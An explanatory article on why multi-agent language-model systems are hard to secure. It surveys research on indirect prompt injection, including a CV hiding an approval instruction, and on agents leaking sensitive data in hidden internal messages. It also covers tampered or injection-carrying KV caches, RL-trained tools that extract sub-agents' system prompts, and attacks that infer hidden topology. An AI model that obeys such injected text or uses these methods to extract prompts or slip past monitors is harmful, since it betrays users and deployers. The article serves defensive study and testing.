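# Why systems of several language-model agents are hard to analyse for security: hidden messages, trust between agents and injections that spread

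## What is a multi-agent system, and how is one attacked?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that share a task and pass messages to one another. One agent might search the web while another queries a database and a third writes the email that reports the result. Much of the research on the security of these systems concerns prompt injection, a weakness of language models in which text that a model should only read can steer what it does. In a multi-agent system, one agent may read the text and another may act on it.

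### From a language model to an agent

A large language model takes in text, called its context, and produces a continuation. The context is the only information the model has beyond what it learned in training. Developers usually begin the context with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's job and its limits. The rest of the context consists of the user's messages, the model's earlier output and any documents the surrounding software has fetched.

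A tool is a function, such as reading a file or sending an email, that the model can call through the surrounding software. The model only writes text, so it calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments. The software then runs the function and adds the result to the context as more text. An agent is a system that repeats these steps in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the software behind the company's coding agent puts the user's input into a prompt, queries the model, runs the tools the model calls, adds the results and repeats the cycle until the model gives a final answer.

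The loop allows an agent's mistake to affect its later decisions. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that a failure in a standalone model usually ends with the bad text, unless a person or another program acts on it. An agent's bad output can be a tool call that alters a file or a stored memory. When the agent reads the altered version a few turns later, the error influences what it does next.

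### How agents connect

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The number of underlying models doesn't matter, so ten agents running on the same model count as a multi-agent system. A single agent that drafts, criticises and checks its own work does not.

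Topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In the topology that matters most here, an agent called the orchestrator receives the user's request and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which take tasks only from other agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends this layout to teams new to the field. Its diagram is a star, or a tree if the sub-agents have sub-agents of their own.

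In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, any agent can write to any other. The code examples in Anthropic's *Async Multi-Agent Orchestration with Claude* include a fixed team in which every agent has its own inbox, and a version with sub-agents.

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, through shared memory. One agent leaves a note or a database entry, and another reads it later. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists this "shared-state" design as suited to work where agents build on each other's findings. In November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database, among other tools, to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

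Two open standards cover the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to tools and data sources, and its current specification dates from 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined MCP at the foundation that August. A2A treats the other agent as opaque. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the calling agent gets a task number, a series of status updates and a card describing the other agent, but it cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

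### One harmless request, message by message

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system small enough to follow in full. It has an orchestrator, a database agent that can run queries, and a notification agent that can send email and Slack messages. The user asks the system to summarise all job applicants' information and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The exchange takes twelve messages, including the request.

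| No. | From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Orchestrator | The request |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Database agent | An instruction to retrieve the complete applicant information |
| 3 | Database agent | Query tool | A query for everything in the applicant database |
| 4 | Query tool | Database agent | The applicants' records |
| 5 | Database agent | Orchestrator | The same records, as the agent's answer |
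| 6 | Orchestrator | Summarising model | The records, with an instruction to summarise them |
| 7 | Summarising model | Orchestrator | A summary giving each applicant's name, job and years of experience |
| 8 | Orchestrator | Notification agent | An instruction to send Julie the summary on Slack, with the summary pasted in |
| 9 | Notification agent | Slack tool | Julie's name and the text to send |
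| 10 | Slack tool | Notification agent | A confirmation |
| 11 | Notification agent | Orchestrator | The confirmation, as the agent's answer |
| 12 | Orchestrator | User | The final answer |

Messages 2 to 11 are intermediate messages, meaning text or data passed within the system between the request and the final answer. Messages 6 and 7 exist because Peters-Gill and colleagues were testing a defence that has a separate model, without access to sensitive tools, read untrusted text. A simpler orchestrator would write the summary itself.

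Message 8 combines an instruction from the orchestrator with text that came from the database. The notification agent receives both together as a request from its user, because in this design each sub-agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. This run is harmless, but Peters-Gill and colleagues later got an attack through at this point. The notification agent can also send email, although it doesn't do so in this run.

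### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instruction. In a direct injection, the attacker supplies the text as the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content that the model will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a database record. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit the distinction to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023).

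*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. In the three-agent system, an applicant whose own words end up in the database would be in much the same position.

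David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model can't keep instructions and data apart as a database can. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the programmer set the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately, as a value that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It receives everything as one run of tokens (words and fragments of words) and only predicts the next token. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf.

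Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give each its proper weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity preserves these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which tag a passage carried. Only the tags differed, so the probe could learn nothing else. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening.

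The probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when all the tags were removed, and 85% when Ye and colleagues tagged the entire conversation as user text. The way the text was written therefore affected the probe's estimate more than the tags did.

The gardening test used a single model, but other models showed the same pattern when text written like a user's request appeared under a tool tag, as happens in an indirect injection. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate also rose with the confusion the probe measured, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, though a steep one, and it fits the explanation that models rely on how text sounds.

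*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of numerical representation without enforcing a separation between them. The proof does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it leaves open what developers can achieve by enforcing a separation.

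Evidence of how often these attacks succeed comes from experiments. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect injection against 13 models, most of them from 2025. About 8,600 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could read the agent's conversation before writing their text. Still, even a 0.5% success rate gives defenders limited reassurance, because an attacker can easily try again.

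Existing ways of marking off data therefore lower the risk without removing it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful but says they don't create a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as "best-effort heuristics". A more radical option is to rebuild the model. In *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026), researchers trained two small models, of four and seven billion parameters, to take the system prompt, the user's text and the model's own replies as separate streams. Both were more robust to injection than versions trained on a single stream, but the result may not hold for the far larger models that companies deploy as agents.

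### Where the attacker stands

Indirect injection is the method of an outsider, and outsiders are only one kind of attacker. Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions:

- An external attacker controls content or services that the system reads. A job applicant who writes an injection into an application form is one.
- A user-level attacker has legitimate access to the front door and can send the orchestrator requests.
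- A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents, for instance a notification agent from a dishonest supplier.
- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the message router, the common memory or the monitoring service. Yang and colleagues put control of the coordinating agent here too.

Two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can alter other agents' messages, write to shared memory or call a powerful tool. An analyst therefore has to specify the attacker's abilities as well as their position, along with what the system is supposed to protect.

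The analyst then has to trace where the attacker's influence enters, what it passes through, what it reaches, and with what authority it can act there. Suppose a malicious instruction sits in one applicant's record. It enters through the query result, passes through the database agent's answer and the orchestrator's summary, and reaches the notification agent, which can send messages and email. The database agent cannot send either, even if an attacker fully controls it, and the notification agent cannot query the database. An analyst who inspected either agent alone would miss what the two can do together.

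A finding is about multi-agent systems only if the attack path also runs through the connection between agents. An agent that follows an injected instruction may do the same when working alone. Yang and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the link between the agents and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears.

Three obstacles make these paths hard to establish. Most messages along them are hidden from the user and from outside testers. Agents tend to trust one another and act on messages whose origin they cannot check. Injected instructions can spread, in some experiments by copying themselves from agent to agent. These problems are worse when the agents belong to different organisations. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, note that such agents often have no common authority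 to confirm their identities, and that each organisation typically keeps its own logs, so nobody has a record of the whole path.

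## Which messages do users and testers not see?

In the applicant example, the user sees only the request and the final answer, and the other ten of the twelve messages are intermediate. Julie gets the summary in Slack but not the records behind it. An outside tester who can only send requests sees what the user sees, plus any effects they can watch for, such as a message arriving in an account they control.

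### Who can see what

Besides the user and the tester, these systems involve the company that builds and deploys the application and the provider that runs the model behind it.

| What is passed or set up | End user | Outside tester | Deploying company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's rewritten request | No | No | Yes, unless the provider encrypts it | Yes |
| Sub-agents' system prompts | No | No | Those it wrote itself | Yes |
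| Sub-agents' replies | No | No | Yes, unless the provider encrypts them | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | No | Only outside effects | Yes for tools it runs; otherwise it depends on the provider | Yes |
| Shared memory | No | No | Yes, if it runs the store | Whatever the agents read or write |
| Topology | No | No | Usually | Yes, if it hosts the orchestration |

"No" means not by default: an application can show its users more, and testers can sometimes get agents to reveal their prompts or the system's layout. "Yes" for the provider means only that its servers process the text, not that anyone there reads it. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider.

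Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which one company is both deployer and provider. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then writes a task for each sub-agent, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on the work. The sub-agents search, filter what they find and report back. Another agent adds citations, and the user receives the finished report.

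The rewritten request can go wrong without the user knowing. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, and at first Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. It found out by adding tracing. Even a company that owns the whole system therefore sees the intermediate messages only if it records them.

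Some content also bypasses the orchestrator. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save large outputs, such as code or reports, to an external store and send the orchestrator only a reference. This saves tokens and avoids copying errors, but a log of the orchestrator's conversation may not contain the text that another agent later opens.

Companies that build on someone else's service can see quite different things depending on the provider. In Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service, each sub-agent has a separate thread with its own conversation history, but the agents share a filesystem and a set of stored credentials. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that the deploying company can list and stream the threads. According to Anthropic's *Sessions*, a reference page for programmers, the session record also lists the agents that the coordinator may start, with their full definitions.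 The company can also follow in a web console which agent did what and in what order, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

OpenAI's guide to its beta multi-agent mode describes a similar but less complete view. The response labels each item with the path of the agent that produced it, so a company can reconstruct the tree of agents. Sub-agents' text and their calls to the company's own tools are readable, but the models' reasoning is encrypted. OpenAI also adds its own instructions for the orchestrator and the sub-agents to those the company writes.

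According to its documentation, xAI's service shows customers the least. It returns the leader's tool calls and final response. It encrypts everything from the sub-agents, including their reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and returns this material only on request. A customer can keep the encrypted block to continue a conversation, but can't read it. If a sub-agent read a web page containing an injection and the leader then made a harmful tool call, the customer would see the call but not that the sub-agent had read the page.

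Even a company with full access may be unable to inspect every agent before a run, because some may not exist yet. By default, an agent in Claude Managed Agents can define new sub-agents as it works, and it can write a program that runs many agents in phases, with a system prompt for each. OpenAI's root agent decides during the run which sub-agents to create, with no fixed limit on the depth of the tree. A security review of the prompts and topology may therefore not describe the system that handles a later request. Companies can restrict Claude Managed Agents to a list of agents they have defined in advance, which makes such a review more useful.

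### Why companies hide the messages

The most ordinary reason for hiding messages between agents is readability. A user who asks for a research report doesn't want the notes of ten sub-agents. OpenAI's sample code shows the user the root agent's text and sends the rest to a log, and xAI says its encryption keeps the default response "clean and focused". Readability explains why xAI leaves the material out by default, but not why it encrypts it. Protecting trade secrets is another plausible motive, since a competitor that saw the prompts and the division of labour could copy them.

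Privacy can also limit what the company's own staff see. Anthropic monitors the decision patterns of its research agents and the structure of their interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. Such monitoring could show that an agent called an unusual tool, but not the sentence that led it to do so. Yang and colleagues say that more extensive monitoring helps defenders detect and attribute attacks, but also gathers sensitive data in the monitoring system, which then needs protecting.

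Messages are also hidden when the provider runs the orchestration on its own servers, because the deploying company sees only what the provider chooses to return. The same is true of another organisation's agent connected through A2A, because A2A treats agents as opaque by design.

The reason a message is hidden determines what an analyst can do about it. If a company has left messages out for readability, they probably still exist in a log that it can give to the analyst. If it has restricted access for privacy, it may need to redact the log or get permission before sharing it. If the provider has encrypted the messages, the company has nothing readable to hand over. In all of these cases, the analyst cannot examine the messages until they get access. Yang and colleagues point out that claims about a defence can only cover the interactions it can observe, and the same applies to a security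 test.

### What a check of final answers misses

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much sensitive data moves through the hidden messages. It describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare workflow that sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, then returned an appointment confirmation. Anyone checking only the confirmation would have found nothing wrong.

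The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario contains a task and a "vault" of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses, account numbers or salaries. Two experts in the relevant domain rated whether the task required each field, and the allowed set contains only the fields that both rated as definitely or probably required. The median vault has 29 fields, of which the task requires three. A leak occurs when a vault field outside the allowed set appears in a channel.

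El Yagoubi and colleagues define seven channels:

- the final output
- messages between agents
- inputs to tools
- outputs from tools
- shared memory
- system logs
- files and other stored products of the work

Of these, they measured only final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory at scale. They measured tool inputs and logs on a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Tool outputs and stored files appear only in a small demonstration.

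Every scenario ran on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. Excluding 21 runs that timed out or were not fully captured left 4,979 paired runs. Half the scenarios were harmless, and the other half included an attack.

Detection had three tiers. The first searched for canaries, unique marker strings that the researchers had planted in the data. The second looked for recognisable formats such as social security or credit card numbers. In the third, a language model judged whether the text paraphrased a sensitive fact, such as by saying that a patient was being treated for diabetes without giving the diagnostic code.

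Most leaks were found only when the third tier was added. On a labelled test set, the canaries alone found 8% of the leaks, the first two tiers together found 18%, and all three found 93%. A company that scans its agents' messages for card numbers would therefore miss most of what this study counts as leaks. The judge missed 7.4% of leaks and flagged 4.8% of clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the misses, but the false alarms raise the rates. A domain expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed that 94 were leaks.

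In the multi-agent runs, messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. Final outputs leaked in 43.2% of the single-agent runs, so the multi-agent system looks safer when judged by final outputs alone. At least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9% of the multi-agent runs. Shared memory did not add to that total, because every run with a memory leak also leaked through another channel.

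In the paper's tests, checks of final outputs miss about 61% of the runs that leak. The paper's headline figure, that such checks "miss 41.7% of violations", understates this because it is a share of all runs, including those that don't leak. The full text confirms that in 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, the final output was clean but an internal channel leaked. Overall, 68.9% of runs leak somewhere, and a check of the final outputs catches the 27.2% that leak there.

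The same calculation for each model gives an uncomfortable result:

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages between agents leaked | Only an internal channel leaked | Leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |
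| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| All | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% | 61% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both its final outputs and its internal messages. It also had the largest share of leaking runs that an output check would miss, because its final outputs so rarely leaked. A tester who ranked these models by their answers would correctly put Claude far ahead of GPT-4o, but would have little idea how much either model leaked in internal messages.

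Filtering the final output does not stop leaks in internal messages. In a separate set of harmless scenarios chosen to stress-test defences, an output filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31% because the filter did not check internal messages.

### Is unnecessary sharing a leak?

Nobody outside the system saw most of this data, and a patient may lose nothing when a scheduling agent sends a diagnosis to a verification agent at the same hospital. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish between a breach of policy, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, an increased risk of exposure, and an actual breach, in which an unauthorised party gets the data. Their benchmark mainly measures the first. They argue that excess sharing still matters because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations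 to limit their use of personal data to what is necessary, and because a compromised agent or a carelessly stored log can turn it into an actual breach.

The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the agents needed the data. To test this, the researchers built a filter that removed disallowed fields from internal messages and memory. Over 120 scenarios, the filter reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% and task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the sharing was therefore unnecessary, though some tasks depended on it. When the researchers blocked all sharing of sensitive data in another 50 scenarios, completion dropped to between 35% and 65%.

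The objection is weaker for tool inputs, which can go to outside services. In the smaller sample, agents sent sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, so the data left the system whether or not anyone misused it.

The 68.8% figure is also a poor guide to attacks, because the agents overshared about equally whether or not anyone was attacking them. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of the harmless runs, 70.6% of the runs with a weak attacker and 66.3% of those with a strong one.

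In a sample of harmless scenarios on four popular frameworks for building agents, messages between agents leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the higher rate in their main experiment to the attacks it included, but even its harmless runs leaked twice as often as those in the sample. The 120-scenario test also included attacks and ran on two of the same frameworks, yet its starting rate was just 31.5%. Much of the difference must come from something else in the set-up, so a company shouldn't expect 68.8% in its own system.

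The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and are several generations behind the models in the current Anthropic and OpenAI documentation. Every multi-agent run had just two agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues add that the lower leak rate in the final outputs may come from the more structured prompts in the two-agent version rather than the division of labour. The specific rates may well not carry over to current models or larger teams, but there too, a final output with no leaked data is weak evidence that the agents' messages had none.

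### Messages that are not text

The hidden messages described so far are text, which someone with the right access could log and read. In some experimental systems, agents instead pass each other their key-value (KV) caches. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer, and stores them in this cache to use as it generates more text. An agent that receives another's cache can continue from it without processing the original text.

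Companies already move caches between machines that run the same model. Passing caches between different models is newer and still mostly research, although the first hosted services have appeared. The attraction is speed, and perhaps accuracy, since a short written summary may leave out something the cache retains.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tests this kind of exchange on questions whose evidence is divided among several specialist agents. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full KV cache. A verifier could read the statements and reject a specialist, but it couldn't interpret the caches. On 65 questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B, the coordinator gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time with caches and 23.1% with text alone, a gap that could be chance in so small a set. The caches in this test averaged 279 megabytes per question.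 On 7,405 questions from another benchmark the gap was larger, 45.0% with caches against 24.4% with text alone.

Brito and Baquero then tampered with one specialist's cache but left its written statement unchanged. Replacing part of the cache with random numbers, or multiplying that part by eight, reduced the coordinator's accuracy from 32.3% to zero. Switching on the verifier raised accuracy only to about 15%, because the statements still looked plausible. A check for abnormally large numbers in the cache caught both kinds of tampering every time, but it caught none of the 65 cases in which the attacker had full access to the coordinator's model and used it to craft a harmful cache with numbers of normal size. These caches reduced accuracy to 7.7%.

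Their more promising defence checks whether the cache has been altered, without trying to interpret it. The system uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic code from the specialist's identity, the session, the written statement and the contents of the cache. The coordinator rejects any cache that doesn't match its code. In a replay of recorded runs, this check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The recordings lacked the full caches, so the replay relied on stored descriptions of them, but separate tests on actual cache data showed that the check detects a change to a single number. The check protects a cache only after an honest specialist has produced it, because a compromised specialist can attach a valid code to a malicious cache.

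Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that a cache can also carry an ordinary prompt injection past a defence. They studied exchanges between different models, which require a trained converter, called a mapper, to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use. Three model families, four types of mapper and two sets of mapper training data gave 24 combinations, and they tested injections on eight of them.

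The main agent in that test ran on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The sub-agent ran on a smaller model without this training. The sub-agent read a document containing a planted instruction to print a certain word, and its cache went through the mapper to the main agent, which wrote the answer. When the main agent read the documents itself, it followed 0.4% of the injections. When it received the sub-agent's cache, it followed between 26% and 30% with the four mappers trained on the default data, and 44.2% with the worst of the eight mappers. The lowest result was 1.9%, but there the main agent often refused the whole request.

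Baser and colleagues ran a control without a mapper to check whether the mapper had broken the defence. They had the original, undefended version of the same 8-billion-parameter model read the document, then gave its cache directly to the defended version. The defended version followed 31.9% of the injections, compared with 34.7% for the undefended model working alone. The training had evidently taught the defended model to read untrusted text differently, which helped little when another model read the text for it.

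Baser and colleagues also trained a correction for incoming caches. It reduced the injection success rate from 29.6% to 10.0%, partly by making the main agent refuse more often. A stricter version stopped every injection, but the agent then refused 94% of the inputs containing injections and 18% of the clean ones. The models were small and the planted instruction was harmless, so the percentages may not hold for large commercial systems.

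The two attacks leave different gaps in a text log. In the injection experiment, a log of the sub-agent's tool results could still contain the planted instruction, since the sub-agent read it as text, but it would not show a message carrying the instruction to the main agent. In Brito and Baquero's experiment, the harmful content never existed as text, and the only readable record is a written statement that looks normal. Baser and colleagues showed that a translated cache can leak the prompt it encodes, so an attacker who obtains one may learn more from it than an auditor does.

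## Can a tester find the weak points from outside?

An outside tester can find some weak points, but a test that finds none is weak evidence that none exist. In the applicant example, suppose a tester suspects that the notification agent would email confidential records to any address it was given. The tester can only send requests to the orchestrator and watch their own inbox. If no email arrives, they can't tell whether the notification agent refused, the orchestrator gave the task to the database agent instead, or the orchestrator reworded the task and dropped the part that mattered.

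### Three hurdles and one visible result

For an attack that starts with a user's request, the chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(routed) × P(survives | routed) × P(takes effect | routed and survives)

"Routed" means that the orchestrator gives the request to the sub-agent under test. "Survives" means that the attacker's instruction remains after the orchestrator rewrites the request, and "takes effect" means that the sub-agent acts on it. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the attempts that passed the earlier steps.

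Very different systems can have the same overall attack success rate. Suppose that in one system, the orchestrator routes 20% of the test requests to the right sub-agent, half of those survive rewriting, and the sub-agent obeys 90% of what arrives. In a second system, 95% reach the right sub-agent, 95% of those survive rewriting, and the sub-agent obeys 10%. Attacks succeed about 9% of the time in both, but only the orchestrator's routing and rewriting protect the first system's sub-agent. An attacker who learns to phrase requests for that orchestrator could succeed close to 90% of the time, whereas better phrasing for the second system's orchestrator could raise the success rate to at most 10%.

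Automated testing tools get little feedback even from a single agent. In *AgentVigil*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) tested single agents by planting text in content the agents read, and learned from each attempt only whether it had succeeded. They warn that such sparse feedback can reduce a search to random guessing. To counter this, they tried each text on many tasks and gave it extra credit for succeeding on a task where all earlier attempts had failed. When an attack must also get past an orchestrator, a failure is even less informative, because the tester doesn't know which obstacle to work on.

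An attacker who wants information back also needs it to reach the final output. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the probability of stealing a hidden prompt as the product of the probabilities that the query reaches the agent, that the agent leaks the prompt, and that the leaked text survives every later agent and appears in the final output. An agent can therefore leak a secret without the tester seeing it, much as the internal leaks in AgentLeak never appeared in the final answer.

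### Measuring routing separately

In *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each test reached its target and how often it succeeded. They built ReMAS, a tool that tries to make a target sub-agent reveal its system prompt. In their test systems, an orchestrator picks one of three sub-agents and may rewrite the request before forwarding it. That sub-agent then answers the user directly. The targets came from seven categories, such as coding, search and translation, and every sub-agent had explicit instructions to refuse requests for its prompt. During a test, ReMAS receives only the target's name or general function and the final response.

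ReMAS consists of two language models that Jia and colleagues trained separately by reinforcement learning, one to get the sub-agent to reveal its hidden prompt and the other to get the request past the orchestrator. The first model rewrites known extraction requests, and its reward depends on how closely the sub-agent's reply matches the real hidden prompt. The second writes the text around the request. Its reward depends on how much of the request reaches the sub-agent unchanged, and is zero if the orchestrator picks the wrong sub-agent.

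Jia and colleagues compared ReMAS with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, three existing methods that use a language model to devise attacks on a single model. Each method made 100 attempts per category. The table gives the results for the coding sub-agent and the averages over all seven categories. The "when reached" columns show the success rate divided by the routing rate.

| Method | Coding: reached | Coding: succeeded | Coding: succeeded when reached | All seven: reached | All seven: succeeded | All seven: succeeded when reached |
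|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 14% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| TAP | 12% | 1% | 8% | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 52% | 16% | 31% | 62% | 21% | 34% |
| ReMAS | 99% | 89% | 90% | 99% | 81% | 81% |

The division assumes that every successful attempt reached its target. That is reasonable here, because a judging model compared each answer with the target's actual prompt.

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded four times as often as PAIR against the coding sub-agent, almost entirely because its requests reached that sub-agent more often. Once a request arrived, either method succeeded about 30% of the time. Routing explained less of the difference across all seven categories, where AutoDAN-Turbo reached its target 2.6 times as often as PAIR and was also about 1.3 times as likely to succeed on arrival. ReMAS did much better than either method, both at reaching the target and at succeeding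 on arrival.

A low overall success rate may therefore mean that the tests rarely reached the weak agent. Only 14 of PAIR's 100 attempts on the coding sub-agent actually tested it. If all 14 had failed, a tester would have reported no successes in 100 attempts, which puts the overall success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But at the same confidence, 14 failures would show only that attacks reaching the sub-agent succeed less than about 19% of the time. The 29% in the table is just as uncertain, since it is based on four successes.

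PAIR also reached the coding sub-agent less often than a random choice among three would have, probably because a request for confidential instructions doesn't look like a coding job. When Jia and colleagues tried arrangements without this kind of orchestrator, AutoDAN-Turbo performed relatively well. They suggest that these arrangements are closer to the single agents that such methods were made for.

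These results don't show separately how often an attack survived the rewriting and how often it then worked on the sub-agent. ReMAS's 90% on the coding sub-agent combines the two, as do the figures for the other methods. When PAIR's requests failed, the sub-agent may have refused them, or the rewriting may have removed the attack before they arrived.

The experiment was also fairly easy in some respects. The test systems were simulated, and GPT-4o wrote their system prompts. The models behind them had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Prompt extraction was the only goal, and it is easy to check because the answer itself shows whether the attack worked. An instruction that quietly altered shared memory might leave no sign in the answer.

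The main qualification is that ReMAS was black-box only during the tests. Its training used the identity of the chosen sub-agent, the text the orchestrator forwarded and the real hidden prompts, none of which a strict outsider has. Jia and colleagues have shown that a tool trained on transparent systems can work on closed ones of a similar kind. Developing such a tool from final answers alone would be much harder.

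### Inferring the hidden structure

Knowing which agents exist and how they connect would help a tester decide where to look for weak points. It would help an attacker too, and most research on the question takes the attacker's perspective.

MASLeak, a tool built by Wang, Wang and colleagues, sends a query that passes from agent to agent and gathers information on the way. They tested it on 810 synthetic systems of three to six agents, with four models. It was best at working out which agents a system contained and how they were connected. Its average score for identifying the agents, which penalises both missed and invented ones, was between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1, depending on the model. The topologies it reconstructed scored 0.87 to 0.90 for similarity to the real ones.

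MASLeak's results on the agents' contents were more mixed. The paper's headline success rate of 87% for prompts and task instructions matches the average similarity in meaning between the recovered and original text when the agents ran on GPT-4o. On the stricter test of whether the recovered text contained the original, MASLeak scored 72% for system prompts and 80% for task instructions with GPT-4o, and between 52% and 60% for system prompts with the other three models. It identified tools correctly 35% to 71% of the time.

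Most of the shortfall came from attempts that returned nothing. When GPT-4o systems returned a system prompt, its similarity to the original averaged 0.99. Results also varied with topology. On GPT-4o, MASLeak's combined score was at least 0.90 for chains but 0.67 to 0.74 for trees. This fits the idea that information can be lost on its way to the final output, but distance can't be the whole explanation, because fully connected systems also leaked a lot.

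Single-agent methods failed almost completely here as well. Wang and colleagues adapted four of them and added basic ways to pass a query along, but none scored above 0.09 on the combined measure, compared with 0.74 for MASLeak. None of the four recovered any system prompt word for word.

MASLeak did about as well on 20 more realistic applications, with combined scores of 0.79 and 0.81 on two platforms. Ten were published CrewAI applications that the researchers ran on their own machines. Doctoral students built the other ten for the study on Coze, a commercial platform, so these tests weren't quite attacks on other people's live products. MASLeak scored only 0.23 on one of the CrewAI applications, a screenplay writer, so a high average doesn't guarantee much about a particular system.

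*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to work out which agents send messages to which from the system's final output alone. The attack first gets the system to include the intermediate agents' reasoning in its answer, and it recovered between 87% and 96% of these agents' outputs. It then looks for pairs of agents whose texts are unusually similar, assuming that an agent's output will resemble what it has just read. Agents that run on the same model and work on the same task produce similar text anyway, so the attack has to correct for this. Without the correction, it did little better than chance in most tests.

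With the correction, the average AUC was 0.87. The AUC is the probability that the method gives a real link a higher score than a non-existent one, so guessing would produce 0.5. Wu and colleagues report a peak of 0.99 and conclude that simpler topologies are easier to infer. But that peak came from systems with an average of about three agents and three links. Three agents can have at most three links if messages never loop back, so anyone who guessed that every agent sends messages to every later one would have been nearly right. A better indication is the AUC of 0.83 for seven-agent systems, which had about nine of 21 possible links. That is still good enough to guide an attacker.

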